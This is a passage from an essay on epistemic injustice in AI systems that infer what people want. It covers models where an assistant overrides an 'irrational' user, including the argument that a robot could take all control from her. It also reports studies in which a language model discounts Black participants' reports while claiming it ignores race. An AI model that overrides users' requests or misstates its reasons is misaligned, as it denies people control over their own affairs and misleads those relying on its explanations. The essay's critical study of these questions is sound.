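The gain is eventually larger for people who make more mistakes, although it takes longer to appear because the assistant learns less from their orders. The best argument for a low β is that, in this model, an assistant that overrides an error-prone user serves her own preferences.

But the result depends on the model being correct. When Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the model left out some of the things the person cared about, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant things to the model did much less harm. The robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

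Suppose the assistant's model of the trader includes only pay and travelling time, and assumes that nobody wants lower pay or a longer journey. She asks it to apply for a job that pays less and takes longer to reach, because the job leaves her free to mind her grandchildren. No setting of the model makes that request sensible, so the assistant will never carry it out, whatever β it uses. The aid worker who didn't ask when traders work made much the same mistake.

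A wrong estimate of the person's rationality mattered less for a robot that had no starting estimate of what she wanted and chose the wants that best explained her orders. It took the same actions whatever level of rationality it assumed. The fully Bayesian robot, which weighs her orders against its starting estimate, didn't have this protection. In the trader's example, an assistant that started at fifty-fifty would have accepted "I want A" at every β above zero. A low β overrides her only because the assistant had already rated A as less likely than not.

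Milli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard. The robot obeys its first few orders unconditionally and checks whether its model can explain each one. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They concluded that designers should eventually aim for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

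Armstrong and Mindermann described what they called the "darker side" of the argument. If a robot serves an irrational person's preferences better by overruling her mistakes, it serves them better still by taking all control away from her. They admitted that their mathematics had no term for self-determination. The model of Milli and colleagues has none either, since it counts only whether the person gets what she wants and gives no value to carrying out her order for its own sake. Enoch thought that having the last word was valuable even for a woman whose preferences had been shaped by injustice, so he would say that both models leave out half of what matters.

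The question remains open. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) still see a need to say that machines exist to carry out people's will, should sometimes refuse, and will sometimes be wrong to refuse.

### Ten raters

A chatbot's training usually draws on many raters. They compare or grade its answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they favour more likely. Since raters make mistakes, engineers often weight them by reliability. The classic method, which the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates the right answers and each rater's error rates together, without an answer key.

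Imagine ten raters, whose attention never slips, marking 100 pieces of advice as helpful or harmful. All ten agree that 40 are helpful and 40 are harmful. The remaining 20 tell people to move far from their families for better pay. Eight raters always call this advice helpful, but the other two always call it harmful because they come from places where relatives are the only insurance anyone has.

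1. The method starts from the majority view, which makes 60 pieces of advice helpful and 40 harmful.
2. It compares each rater with that result. The eight have made no errors. The two have called 20 of the 60 helpful pieces harmful, an error rate of one in three.
3. It works out the right answers again, giving less weight to votes from raters with high error rates. The 20 disputed pieces stay helpful, so the error rates stay the same and the method stops.

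From then on, when one of the two calls something harmful, the odds that it is harmful rise about threefold. When one of the eight does so, they rise about a hundredfold, assuming an error rate of 1 per cent for the eight so that nobody counts as infallible. These multipliers play the same role as e^β. Suppose the two then call some advice about loans harmful, and one of the eight calls it helpful. A simple vote would come out two to one for harmful. The weighted method puts the chance that the advice is harmful at only 6 per cent, because the two have lost credibility on loans over their views about families.

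The method assumes that every question has one right answer and that raters err independently. Under those assumptions, two people are extremely unlikely to make the same 20 mistakes. A human supervisor might ask them about it, but the method cannot allow for the possibility that their shared answers reflect something they know.

This kind of weighting can help a great deal when there is a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's way of life, such as whether a product belongs under breakfast cereals. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated shop products being labelled by twelve people, two of whom tended to give wrong answers. With three labels for each product, Dawid and Skene's method recovered the correct label 88.2 per cent of the time, compared with 81.2 per cent for a majority vote. Without the two bad labellers, the advantage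 shrank to about three percentage points.

Some recent methods for training AI models give more weight to judgments that raters agree on. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability score for each rater and gives less weight to "ambiguous or controversial comparisons". *RA-DPO* (2026) trains models to detect sexism. It treats the majority's label as correct, and one version counts an example twice if at least five in six annotators agree. If the only woman among six annotators calls a remark sexist and the five men disagree, that version labels the remark as not sexist and counts it twice in training.

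*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes genuine disagreement between people from unreliable answers, and proposes giving less weight to raters who contradict themselves. This is a better test for the two dissenters, who would pass easily because they never contradict themselves. The Bhil villagers might fail it, because they asked a farming project for whatever it seemed able to supply and would have asked a different visitor for something else.

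### Who gets which β?

When Milli and Jeon and their colleagues were writing, designers usually set one β for everybody, and many still do. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods for learning from demonstrations need the designer to choose it. In tests in small simulated worlds, when there was little data, the paper's method did best if it assumed that the demonstrator was less rational than she was. That gives engineers a defensible reason to set β low for a new user. But the tests were about behaviour, not speech, so in the trader's case they would be a reason to distrust her clicks.

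Other recent work tries to fit β to the person or the occasion. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) estimates a separate value for each person from her own choices, so nobody's credibility depends on her group. However, the standard formula contains only β multiplied by the reward, so someone who cares mildly and chooses carefully can look exactly like someone who cares a lot and chooses carelessly, unless the designer has further information about how much they care or how carefully they choose.

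Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let rationality depend on facts about the rater, such as "gender, age, or other demographic factors". Their aim is reasonable, because raters differ in expertise and attention, and a model that ignores this will draw the wrong conclusions from their answers. But they fit a single reward function for everyone. If older women consistently want something different from other raters, the model can't represent that difference and can account for their answers only by assigning them a lower rationality.

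The value can fall to zero or below, which Liu and colleagues interpret as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". At −0.5, the trader's "I want A" would lower the probability of A from 0.20 to 0.13. The aid worker who took her insistence as a sign of conditioning reasoned the same way. Liu and colleagues learn these values from data, so better data could correct them, but the data consist of how well each group's answers fit the reward function that everyone shares.

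In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) set β separately for each human choice. A language model estimates the probability, D, that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and β is then 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))). Here θ is the value of D at which β is 0.5, and k controls how steeply β falls as D rises past θ. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, for example, a choice that looks 20 per cent likely to be biased gets a β of 0.95, and one that looks 80 per cent likely gets 0.05.

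Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trap people. In the best known, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely. In the training data, the biased answer was preferred three times out of four, but the model their method produced still preferred the unbiased answer more often. For some biases, the language model's judgments about what to distrust were backwards, and the researchers had to reverse them using 20 checked examples for each kind of bias.

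They could check because those questions have correct answers, but nobody has an independent way to check whether the trader wants to keep her stall. Horter and colleagues also mention a strong preference for immediate rewards as a bias. A language model that learned this might dismiss impatient choices as readily as the patient deciders in Cologne did.

Making β depend on the answer creates a further problem. Horter and colleagues do this deliberately, so that people who avoid the trap get full credit. But when there is no correct answer, it can amount to believing people when they agree with the system. Suppose the trader's answers are as reliable as a β of 2 implies. The assistant uses 2 if she says she wants a job, the answer it predicted, and 0.5 if she says she wants help with the stall. Just asking people like her would then, on average, lower the probability it assigns to the stall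 from 0.20 to 0.10. An aid worker who dismisses her refusal but would trust her agreement makes the same mistake. A surprising answer is more likely to be a slip, but a single β already allows for that, so lowering β for surprising answers counts the same doubt twice.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also leaves human comparisons at full weight when the model agrees with them and adjusts only those the model contradicts. This worked well in tests where 10 to 30 per cent of the labels had been flipped, because a label that contradicted the general pattern was often a flipped one. The method's mathematical guarantee covers labels that are simply right or wrong, and the paper leaves degrees of reliability for later work. Labels from a person with unusual preferences also contradict the general pattern, even though they haven't been flipped.

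*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models people who are still finding out what they want, which could help the trader. β describes how badly someone pursues a fixed goal and can't by itself describe learning, so the paper adds the assumption that a person's idea of what is good for her gets closer to the truth over time. The trader may have opened most of those job adverts before she heard that the agency makes loans to stallholders. An assistant that used a single β for all her clicks would count those early ones as heavily as yesterday's, but one that allowed for learning could give them less weight than what she says now.

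## Can an AI system commit testimonial injustice, and what does scale add?

If designers set β too low, the market trader suffers a credibility deficit and loses as much as she would if a person disbelieved her. But Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice also requires a prejudiced hearer who sincerely misjudges the speaker, and it is doubtful that software can be such a hearer.

### Where would the prejudice be?

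The simplest answer is that people commit the injustice. A designer who sets β low because he thinks poor women don't know their own minds has an ordinary prejudice, and the assistant only carries out his judgement. This answer leaves Fricker's definition intact, but there may be no prejudiced person involved. An engineer can estimate a low β for a whole group from data without any opinion of the group, and a loan officer may then trust the assistant's estimate only because it looks like a measurement. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, point out that algorithmic testimonial injustice depends on a credibility excess. People have to trust the system more than it deserves before they will disbelieve someone because of it, and they can overtrust it without being prejudiced.

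Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, focus on the speaker's position rather than the hearer's mind. On their account, an epistemic injustice occurs when someone wrongly loses credibility, or standing as a knower, because of a marginal or subordinate social position. They mainly blame people's inability to see how a data-driven system reached its result or to get a mistake corrected. Anybody can be in a subordinate position to an institution that uses such a system, so their examples range from prison inmates to university staff. In one case, which Kay and colleagues summarise, a prisoner wrongly lost his chance of parole because of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. He gave human supervisors evidence for his case but stayed in prison.

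Symons and Alvarado also hold that a person can suffer this injustice even when she benefits from a decision, as may happen when someone helps her because he assumes she can't help herself. In the University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*, Alvarado extends the point to algorithms that are better than people at a task. Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that the trader would earn more in a waged job. She still has a complaint if it gives her request for help with the stall no weight because she is poor.

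The definition is very wide, though. If a bank's software confuses a customer with someone of the same name and nobody will look into it, he has a serious complaint, but it has little to do with what Fricker set out to describe. A middle position would keep the two features of prejudice that matter most to the speaker: it attaches to her social group, and it doesn't yield to evidence. Software can have both features without having attitudes. If a score rises for every member of a group, and nobody can correct it when it is wrong about one of them, she gets much the same treatment as she would from a prejudiced official. Whoever could have given her a way to correct it, and didn't, is to blame.

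In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) spread control over medical systems among developers, managers, doctors and patients. They require the whole arrangement, people included, to respond to the relevant reasons of everyone involved. If a patient gives a good reason to think the system is wrong about her, something should change. We can check whether it does without settling what goes on inside the machine.

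### Phone data in psychiatry

Digital phenotyping uses data from a person's phone or watch, such as movement, calls and sleep, to infer whether the person is ill or soon will be. Slack and Barclay (2023), in *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, are certain that the data will sometimes contradict what patients say about their own minds. Few such tools had passed clinical tests at the time, so the paper's argument is largely a warning.

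Philip Henson and colleagues followed 63 people with schizophrenia and 27 people without it for three to six months. They worked out each person's usual pattern and looked for days that departed from it. The method caught 89 per cent of relapses (its sensitivity) and correctly raised no alarm in 75 per cent of cases without a relapse (its specificity).

These figures give less reason to doubt a patient than one might expect. Suppose they hold for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are about to relapse. The method flags 89 of those 100, but also 225 of the other 900, so only 28 per cent of flagged patients are about to relapse. Suppose also that half of the patients about to relapse, and 95 per cent of the others, would say they feel well. If a flagged patient says this, the chance that she is about to relapse falls to 17 per cent. A clinician should check on her, but should think she is probably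 right.

She may have left her phone on a table for the afternoon or broken her leg, and she can easily explain this if asked. Slack and Barclay fear that clinicians won't believe her, because psychiatry already tends to treat disagreement as a symptom. They retell the story of a young man in a Munich hospital who said, truthfully, that he was related to the Soviet leader. His psychiatrist took this for a delusion. Another man, Andrew, had a history of psychosis, and staff detained him partly because they considered it grandiose that he wore a suit to his grandmother's funeral.

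Neither story involved a machine. If prejudice about mental illness explains them, it was the clinicians' own, and Fricker's definition applies without difficulty. Phone data could make a clinician who already doubts a patient feel that science supports the doubt, because researchers often call such data objective and contrast them with patients' own reports.

The data could also support the patient. If she says a drug is making her worse and nobody listens, a record of her sleep might back her up. Slack and Barclay accept this and don't oppose the technology. They want results to "at most trigger a conversation", and never to justify detention or forced treatment on their own. They also want patients to help design the tools, but a review they cite found that only four of 132 studies had given people with experience of mental illness a substantial role.

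### An opioid risk score

American states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs. NarxCare, a Bamboo Health product, uses these records to score each patient's risk of an opioid overdose. According to Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, more than 20 states have built it into their statewide programmes. Amer, Gittins and colleagues (2025), in *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics*, report that it is in the health records of providers in over 45 states, where it could influence more than a billion medical encounters a year. They add that there is no evidence that NarxCare is safe or reduces overdose deaths.

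In *Automated opioid risk scores*, Pozzi (2023) describes Kathryn, a young woman whose endometriosis causes severe abdominal pain. A hospital gave her opioids, then sent her home a couple of days later, still unwell and without an explanation. Her gynaecologist stopped treating her. Kathryn eventually worked out that her opioid risk score was high because her sick pets needed strong medicines. She could not find a way to clear her record or a doctor willing to prescribe what she needed.

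Pozzi treats this as hermeneutical injustice. In the score, "high risk" has a meaning of its own, which patients and doctors can neither examine nor amend. Pozzi calls this "automated hermeneutical appropriation". It differs from Carmita Wood's case because people already have the concept of addiction, whereas Wood lacked a concept for the sexual harassment she tried to describe. This approach has the advantage that nobody has to decide whether software can be prejudiced, since Fricker regards hermeneutical injustice as structural, with no individual culprit.

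But once Kathryn found out about the score, she understood her situation better than anyone and could explain it in one sentence about her pets. She needed someone to act on that explanation, which makes her case look more like testimonial injustice. Pozzi does say that the score lowers patients' credibility. In interviews Pozzi quotes, one doctor kept the prescription report secret from patients, and another described confronting them with "It seems like you haven't been very honest with me".

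Some of Kathryn's doctors may also have believed her. Doctors can lose their licences if the authorities think they overprescribe, so a doctor who is sure that a patient is telling the truth may still turn her away. Bamboo Health says that its scores are "intended to aid, not replace, medical decision making", but a doctor who goes against a score takes the risk personally.

Whether the score is unfair to particular groups is harder to establish. Pozzi lists factors that would make it unfair, such as long journeys to a pharmacy, which people in rural areas often make, and a history of sexual abuse, which women report more often than men. The technical description that Bamboo Health released in September 2023, after Pozzi's article, shows a fairly simple statistical model. Wang and colleagues mention inputs such as doses and the numbers of prescribers and pharmacies. People outside the company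 can't tell whether the score ever used the factors Pozzi lists.

Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the model from that description, using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. Bamboo Health reports a precision of 0.75, meaning that three in four of the patients the model flags have the outcome it is meant to predict. The rebuilt models had precisions between 0.01 and 0.32, so between 68% and 99% of their flags were false alarms.

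These results don't show that NarxCare's own score is this inaccurate. The company trained its model on overdose deaths, whereas Wang and colleagues had to use the start of treatment for opioid addiction in the California data and diagnoses of opioid-related harm in the insurance data. Only about 1 per cent of the Californian patients started such treatment, so flagging patients at random would have given a precision of about 0.01. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the company's results are wrong, and they can't find out where the difference comes from because parts of the model are secret.

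Even the company's own precision figure of 0.75 would be less reassuring in an ordinary clinic, where overdose deaths are rarer. The company's data contained one overdose death for about every 100 other patients, and its reported results imply that the model caught about 57 per cent of the deaths. If the 0.75 comes from data with that mix, then in a population of a million patients, of whom 1,000 will die of an overdose, the same model would correctly flag about 570 and wrongly flag about 1,900 others, a precision of only 0.23.

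### From risks to preferences

NarxCare and digital phenotyping infer risks and states of mind or health, not what people want. A relapse or an overdose either happens or doesn't, so researchers with access to the records can eventually count the errors. No later event shows for certain what the trader wanted, so nobody could calculate the precision of "conditioned to refuse". A system that infers preferences could therefore give too little weight to what people say they want for years without anyone being able to measure the error.

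The way an inference changes a listener's interpretation of a request does carry over. People may ask for opioids because they are in pain or because they are addicted. A high score makes the doctor more likely to believe the second explanation and to see the request itself as a symptom. Similarly, a loan officer who has just read that the trader probably wants a job may interpret "I want help with my stall" as confusion or habit.

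An inference about one subject can also damage a person's credibility on another. A prescription record can show that a patient concealed another prescription, which is fair evidence about her honesty, but an overdose risk score isn't evidence of dishonesty, since honest people overdose too. Similarly, an estimate that the trader wants a job isn't evidence of whether she reports her takings truthfully, but it may still make a lender doubt her figures.

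### How language models treat different speakers

People increasingly use language models for work that involves deciding whom to believe, such as sorting job applications. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) tested how models do this with a game that has a mathematically correct answer. One urn contains mostly red chips and another mostly blue. The model learns the colour of one chip from an unidentified urn. Another participant then draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour. The report is true 80 per cent of the time, but the prompt doesn't give that figure, so the model has to estimate how reliable the participant is.

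The model's estimate of a participant's reliability determines how much weight it gives the report. Suppose each urn contains 80 per cent of its main colour and both urns are equally likely. A report of red from someone who correctly reports the colour drawn 80 per cent of the time should raise the probability of the red urn from 50 to 68 per cent. If the model estimates the participant's reliability at 50 per cent, the report changes nothing, just as the trader's word changed nothing for the aid worker who thought the trader would say it anyway.

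Arnold and colleagues varied how the prompt described the participant and kept the chips and reports the same. They ran 6,600 sessions across ten configurations, each a model at a particular setting. The table shows five of these configurations. "Set aside" means that the model put the participant's reliability at exactly 0.5.

| Model and reasoning effort | Set aside, Black participant | Set aside, white participant | Average trust otherwise, Black | Average trust otherwise, white |
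|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Only Luna showed the large gap, and its gap was smaller at low effort. Terra set aside white participants' reports more often than Black participants', and Opus never set a report aside. Luna's average trust, including the reports it set aside, was 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white participants, although both groups were right 80 per cent of the time.

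Arnold and colleagues blame alignment for the deficit. Alignment is the training that teaches models, among other things, not to judge people by race or sex. A model can comply by ignoring the description or, more simply, by ignoring the person's report altogether. They write that the deficit comes "from the correction for prejudice rather than from prejudice itself". Some of the models' responses fit this explanation. For example, Luna wrote that it would not adjust for race, gender or profession, then set aside a Black professor's report.

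Other results fit less well. Luna set aside 67 per cent of the reports from "an Indigenous participant" but rarely gave identity as the reason. Even irrelevant descriptions, such as being left-handed, made models set more reports aside. Models also gave the same justification for very different numbers, so their explanations may be no more reliable than the shoppers' explanations of why they chose a pair of stockings. Arnold and colleagues didn't compare a model before and after alignment training, so their explanation remains an inference.

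If they are right, a speaker can suffer a credibility deficit because of her race even when nothing suggests that the hearer thinks badly of her group. Whenever Luna made an estimate for a Black participant, it was favourable. Fricker's definition would exclude this case, but a Black participant whose true report is given no weight still has reason to object. However, the stakes in the game were imaginary, and participants reported the colour of a chip, not anything about themselves.

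In the urn game, the prompt identifies the speaker, but real users may reveal who they are by how they write. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a new question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots, then gave them to two models, Llama 3 and Qwen3. They chose questions whose answers shouldn't depend on who is asking. In some subject areas, the models' answers differed between Black and white users, or between women and men, on more than half the questions.

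The differences didn't all favour the same people. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for government benefits, although sex made no difference to eligibility. Both tended to recommend seeing a doctor more readily to most groups of non-white users than to white users with the same symptoms. The largest average difference in recommended starting salaries was just over $400.

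Kearney and colleagues measured how the models' answers changed, not how much credibility the models gave users. The conversations also differed in content, not just style, and some users may have said outright who they were. The result on benefits comes closest to a credibility deficit, because the question included every relevant fact and the model still gave women a different answer. Newer models may do better, but if they don't, the trader's assistant could treat her as poor without being told that she is.

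### What scale adds

A prejudiced aid worker can misjudge only the people whose cases reach him, and a trader he disbelieves can try another agency. Suppose that three lenders each wrongly disbelieve an honest trader one time in five, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three turn her away is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If all three rely on one system with the same error rate, the chance rises to 20 per cent because they all misjudge the same people, even though no lender makes more mistakes than before.

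A shared score can also carry an error from one doctor to the next, much as prejudice follows people in Fricker's systematic cases, even if prejudice didn't cause the error. The error in Kathryn's score came from her pets and had nothing to do with her social group. She could no longer get a fresh hearing from another doctor, because each new one could see the same score. Her problem stayed within medicine, though, while the prejudice against Tom Robinson affected his whole life.

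Repetition may also change how speakers see themselves. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* mentions an earlier worry that people suffer a "representational crisis" when their online profile clashes with their self-image. Some might resolve the clash by accepting the profile.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from December 2025. They used other Claude models to rate the conversations and checked a sample of the ratings against human ones. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked "am I wrong" or "what should I do", accepted the answers as verdicts, and rarely pushed back. Severe risks to users' beliefs, values or actions appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, while moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of those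 about relationships and lifestyle.

This is weak evidence that people adopt a machine's view of what they want. When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it was most often by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, which is closer to a credibility excess. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a conversation distorting someone's values. They also found people who had sent messages Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But their method could detect such harm only if the user noticed it and said so in the same conversation.

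If people adopt a system's view of them, the injustice becomes harder to find. Suppose the trader sees only job adverts for a year and starts to say she wants a job. Her account now matches the assistant's estimate, so anyone who looks for disagreements between the two will conclude the assistant was right all along.

### Measuring and auditing the deficit

In *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026) define the testimonial deficit as the gap between a speaker's reliability and the credibility a system gives her. They use inequality measures from economics to describe how credibility and similar goods are distributed across people and how that distribution changes over time.

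Unlike these measures, an average can hide how unevenly a credibility deficit is distributed. If ten speakers are each right 80 per cent of the time, one system might give all ten a credibility of 0.7, while another gives eight of them 0.8 and the other two 0.3. The average deficit is 0.1 in both systems. The Gini index is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 as one person comes to have it all. For the deficits, it is 0 in the first system and 0.8 in the second, where two people have the entire deficit. An auditor would still need the average, since a system that disbelieved everyone equally would also score 0.

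Quaresmini and colleagues tried their measures only in a simulation. They also accept that such numbers can't capture everything wrong with an epistemic injustice, and they leave open what makes the underlying treatment unjust. The formula is also hard to apply in practice because it requires the speaker's true reliability. Arnold and colleagues knew it because they set it at 80 per cent themselves, and psychiatrists could estimate it by following up patients, but nobody has a comparable figure for how reliably the trader says what she wants.

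When the speaker's reliability is known, a single system has an advantage over a hundred officials because outsiders can test it thoroughly. Arnold and colleagues could give a model the same chips and the same report hundreds of times and change only the speaker, whereas an official would soon notice the repetition. An agency that finds a fault in one official also learns little about the others, but correcting a shared system corrects it for everybody.

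They also tested a correction, in which they extended the game to twelve rounds, scored the models on their estimates, and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white participants was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations. Most of these models began by trusting nobody and then learned from each participant's record.

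But an audit can easily measure the wrong thing. Luna set aside 27 per cent of reports from Black male professors and 10 per cent from white ones. It assigned the Black professors higher trust when it did assess them, so both groups averaged 0.77, and comparing only the averages would have revealed no difference. Arnold and colleagues also tried an obvious repair, warning Luna, at low effort, that reports were not always accurate, but the share it set aside rose from 34 to 72 per cent for Black participants and from 13 to 37 per cent for white ones.

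The advantage also depends on access. Anyone with an account can test a public language model, but Wang and colleagues had millions of prescription records and still couldn't find out why their results differed from Bamboo Health's. Even a perfect audit would show the company only how often NarxCare is wrong about patients in general. To correct her record, Kathryn would still need someone at the company or the state agency to listen to her explanation about the pets.

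## What would epistemic humility require?

Fricker's remedy for testimonial injustice mainly concerns how one person listens to another. It might have given Kathryn a more sympathetic doctor, but it would not have corrected her record.

### Correcting one's own judgement

Fricker calls her remedy the virtue of testimonial justice. In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, she says a hearer with this virtue knows he may be prone to a prejudice, has a lasting motive to overcome it, and succeeds reasonably often. She borrows an example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. A woman thinks her son has married beneath him and that his wife is silly and vulgar. Then she admits that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides, "Let me look again." She keeps watching her daughter-in-law and gradually comes to see her differently.

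Fricker expects hearers to correct for their prejudices rather than be free of them, because stereotypes can affect even people who reject them. Usually this means giving the speaker more credibility than they are inclined to. If they can't tell how much more, they should look for further evidence or reserve judgement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker also thinks that getting to know someone can remove a prejudice without deliberate effort. She asks hearers to make an extra allowance for people who lack shared concepts for what they are trying to say.

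If the prejudiced aid worker had this virtue, he would notice that he had thought of conditioning before he thought about the market trader's mornings, and he would phone her neighbours. But even if he knew that he underestimates poor women, he wouldn't know by how much. In the earlier Bayesian example, he would have to work out that his starting estimate should be 0.3 rather than 0.1, and he could easily overshoot.

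The philosopher Benjamin Sherman doubts that such self-criticism works at all. People tend to think their judgements are more objective than they are, so those who re-examine their opinion of a speaker will probably decide they were right, and may become more confident in it. Madva (2019), in *The Inevitability of Aiming for Virtue*, replies that people do catch such mistakes. For example, someone might believe a confident man about a shop's opening hours, find the shop closed, and realise that the less assertive person who disagreed was right. People can also improve with practice, as basketball players do at free throws, even if they still make mistakes.

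An aid worker who overrules a trader's account of what she wants seldom hears how her stall did the following year, so he could make the same mistake for his whole career. Basketball players improve with practice because they see whether the ball goes in. For the aid worker to learn from practice, his agency needs to follow up with the people he doubted and show him the results.

Madva also thinks that Fricker's virtue is incomplete, and that people need to support institutions that produce and share knowledge as well. A man could always judge oppressed speakers accurately but tell everyone else that they are less credible than he knows them to be. He would meet Fricker's main condition, yet it would be absurd to call him virtuous. An aid worker does something similar if she privately believes the trader but writes "conditioned to refuse" because the form requires a reason and that one is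 quick to write.

### Changing the institution

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson goes further and argues that individual virtue is often the wrong remedy. As Christman (2012) explains in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, "Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions"*, she believes that habits which are innocent in each person can add up to injustice across a society. She gives three examples:

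- People judge credibility by markers such as education and accent, which not everyone has had an equal chance to acquire.
- People tend to trust members of their own group.
- People who spend time together come to interpret the world in the same way, and find others harder to understand.

None of these requires contempt for anyone. An aid worker may trust a colleague's opinion of the tailoring course over the trader's because the colleague has a degree and talks like the aid worker. If he examined himself for prejudice against poor women, he might not find any.

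Anderson blames segregation for turning these habits into injustice, because groups that rarely meet as equals have little chance to correct them. Her remedy is integration, which she defines as "comprehensive intergroup association on terms of equality" (quoted in Schlüter, 2021, *Resisting Epistemic Injustices*). Schlüter notes that this fits a well-supported psychological finding that frequent contact between groups of equal status tends to reduce prejudice. An aid agency could apply this remedy by hiring former traders to decide which courses to run. If it hired them only as interpreters, the groups would have contact, but not as equals.

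Schlüter objects that oppressed people also need places where they can question the dominant view without the dominant group watching. Carmita Wood's discussion group was such a place. If her employer had sent a representative to every meeting in the name of integration, the women might never have compared their experiences. The objection is sound, but it limits Anderson's proposal more than it refutes it, because the agency can bring traders into the office where it makes decisions and still stay away from their meetings.

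Fricker accepts much of the structural argument. In *Replies to Alcoff, Goldberg, and Hookway on Epistemic Injustice* (2012), she calls individual virtue only part of the solution and says structural mechanisms are essential. Her example in *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* is the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager whom a white gang stabbed at a London bus stop in 1993. His friend Duwayne Brooks saw the attack and knew where the gang had gone. The police at the scene mistook his distress for aggression, didn't ask him to help search the area, and seem not to have accepted what he told them. An official inquiry later found the Metropolitan Police institutionally racist.

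Fricker explains how this can happen even if few of the officers are racist in private. People take on commitments with a job, and an officer who goes along with his colleagues' jokes and stereotypes makes those attitudes part of what being an officer means. Rejecting them feels like leaving the group. She thinks a good ethos can take hold in the same way. At an aid agency, new staff might learn from colleagues to assume that clients make excuses, or to check a client's reasons before closing a file.

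She also connects being heard with political freedom. On one view of freedom, a wife is unfree if the law would let her husband rape her, even if he would never do it, because she depends on his goodwill. The power to contest mistreatment frees people from such dependence, but nobody can contest anything before a tribunal that won't believe them. By this standard, kind staff aren't enough for the trader, who also needs a way to challenge the file that doesn't depend on who is on duty.

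Institutional rules still depend on people accepting the reasons for them. Christman points to affirmative action in the United States, which many white people have resented and resisted because they never accepted the reasons for it. Similarly, if an agency adds a box to its form for the client's own explanation, staff who think the box is pointless may just write "none given".

Christman also raises the harder problem of claims that nobody yet has the concepts to assess. Some people feel so estranged from a healthy limb that they want a surgeon to amputate it, and they say doctors who refuse aren't hearing them properly. Christman is agnostic about whether the lack of a concept wrongs these people or they have an unusual wish that gives them no claim on others. Doctors can't settle this by being humble. They can keep listening and looking for evidence, but they still have to decide whether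 to operate.

### Should outsiders defer?

Some philosophers think that outsiders should often take the speaker's word instead of weighing the evidence. Pearlman and Williams, in *Why You Ought to Defer*, imagine a non-binary customer who tells a café owner, without explaining why, that a jokey all-gender toilet sign with a mermaid or an alien on it is harmful. They argue that the owner has a prima facie duty to believe the customer, meaning a real duty that stronger reasons can outweigh. In their view, outsiders have this duty when members of a marginalised group speak about their experience as members of it.

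They base the duty partly on evidence and partly on respect. It applies only when the speaker knows more about the matter than the hearer and the hearer has no good reason to doubt her. The speaker also gives her assurance, which goes beyond evidence because, as with a promise, she takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. A hearer who, without good reason, refuses to trust her treats her as less than a full participant in the conversation.

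These conditions narrow the duty. The trader plainly knows more than the aid worker about her own mornings, so he should believe her about them. But she may not know more than the agency about whether the course leads to work. If the agency has good figures on its graduates, the aid worker no longer has a duty to take her word on that point.

Pearlman and Williams also separate believing from acting. If a friend who once lied about a similar matter says that a teacher molested her at school, you may reasonably suspend belief, but you should still comfort her and warn her if a film contains sexual violence. An aid worker who still suspects that the trader has lowered her hopes could likewise act on the trader's word and call off the visits about her attitude. Continuing the visits would insult the trader and waste her time if she is right, while she would lose little from calling them off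 even if she is wrong, because she can take the course next year.

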